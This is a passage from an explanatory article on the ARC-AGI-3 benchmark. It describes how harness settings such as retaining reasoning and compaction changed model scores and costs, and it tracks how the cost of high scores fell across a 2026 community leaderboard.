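OpenAI had tested both features in July and published the results in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its researchers wanted to know why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on simple-looking games even though it had finished Pokémon FireRed. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

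Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth as many output tokens. Sol also solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. OpenAI had an interest in this result and didn't report how much each setting contributed, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra were consistent with it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports a comparison of 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved with both harnesses. The adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. Because both harnesses succeeded in these cases, the saving doesn't come from avoiding long, failed games.

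With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored at max effort with the standard harness. Astra evidently didn't need long reasoning before each move to play these games well. With the standard harness, much of the reasoning that customers would have paid for went into recovering what the model had already worked out.

This curve shift comes from the software around the model, not from better weights or cheaper chips. It also shows how much a published cost can depend on the test's design. At medium effort, Astra cost 2.5 times as much with the standard harness as with the adapter.

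Differences in harness also complicate comparisons between models. Some coverage of Astra's launch compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI estimated that Sol would have scored about 30% with Astra's harness, according to a comment in kibae's forum thread *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra is far ahead with either harness.

François Chollet told The Decoder that general settings are fair if every customer can use them and no one developed them for ARC-AGI-3. He said that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less equal, but he accepted this as long as testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses.

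### Has the cost of an ARC-AGI-3 score begun to fall?

The cost fell quickly on the public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists agents that outside developers built around existing models, with self-reported scores and costs.

| Date (2026) | System | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 Apr | TELL | 43.9% | $1,406 |
| 4 May | DreamTeam | 38.1% | $18,000 |
| 18 May | Vision | 63.1% | $4,788 |
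| 1 Jul | OPINE-World | 78.4% | $1,040 |
| 9 Jul | NOOA | 85.1% | $332 |
| 15 Jul | baseline1 | 99.0% | $400 |
| 19 Jul | Retrodict | 99.9% | $654 |
| 29 Jul | Tycho | 100.0% | $2,986 |

The lowest listed cost of a 60% score fell from $4,788 to $332, about 14-fold, in 52 days. This comparison excludes DreamTeam's $18,000, which would make the fall look much larger, because DreamTeam was never on the frontier. TELL had already scored higher for less than a tenth of the price. Small gains at the top usually add a lot to the cost, and Tycho's perfect score cost 4.6 times as much as Retrodict's 99.9%.

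Several of these systems save money by playing fewer real moves. baseline1 writes a Python program that imitates the game, checks it against the game so far and plans its moves inside the program. Retrodict makes the model test each proposed rule against the recorded history before taking another action. Both use refinement loops like those for the older puzzles, but they check against the game's past moves instead of solved examples.

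baseline1's $400 comes to $16 per game, about a twentieth of what Astra cost on the hidden ones. But the public games are easier by design, and developers can study them while building their agents. Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public set and about 1.5% on the semi-private one. In April, ARC Prize built as much human knowledge as it could into a harness of its own and scored 95.3% on the public games, at a time when the best models scored around 1% or less on the hidden ones without such help.

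Much less cost data is available for the hidden games. The lowest known cost for any score above 60% is $17,332, for Astra's max-effort run with the adapter. ARC Prize confirmed GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% in November, but TecStudio gives no cost for the run. The new model's list prices are 20% lower for input and output and 60% lower for cached input. If it used the same tokens as GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run, the run would have cost between $7,500 and $15,000, depending on how much of the bill was for cached input. That fall would be small compared with those on ARC-AGI-1.

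Cheap models have so far reduced the cost of only the lowest scores. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 3.3%, about twice what Opus 4.8 scored for $10,000. The cost of DeepSeek's run is unknown, but it was probably far lower, since $10,000 would buy about 8 billion output tokens even at the model's peak price. No cheap model is known to have come near Astra's score of 99.9%, which was only three months old in early December 2026. On ARC-AGI-1, 19 months passed before a model matched o3-preview's best result at two cents per task.
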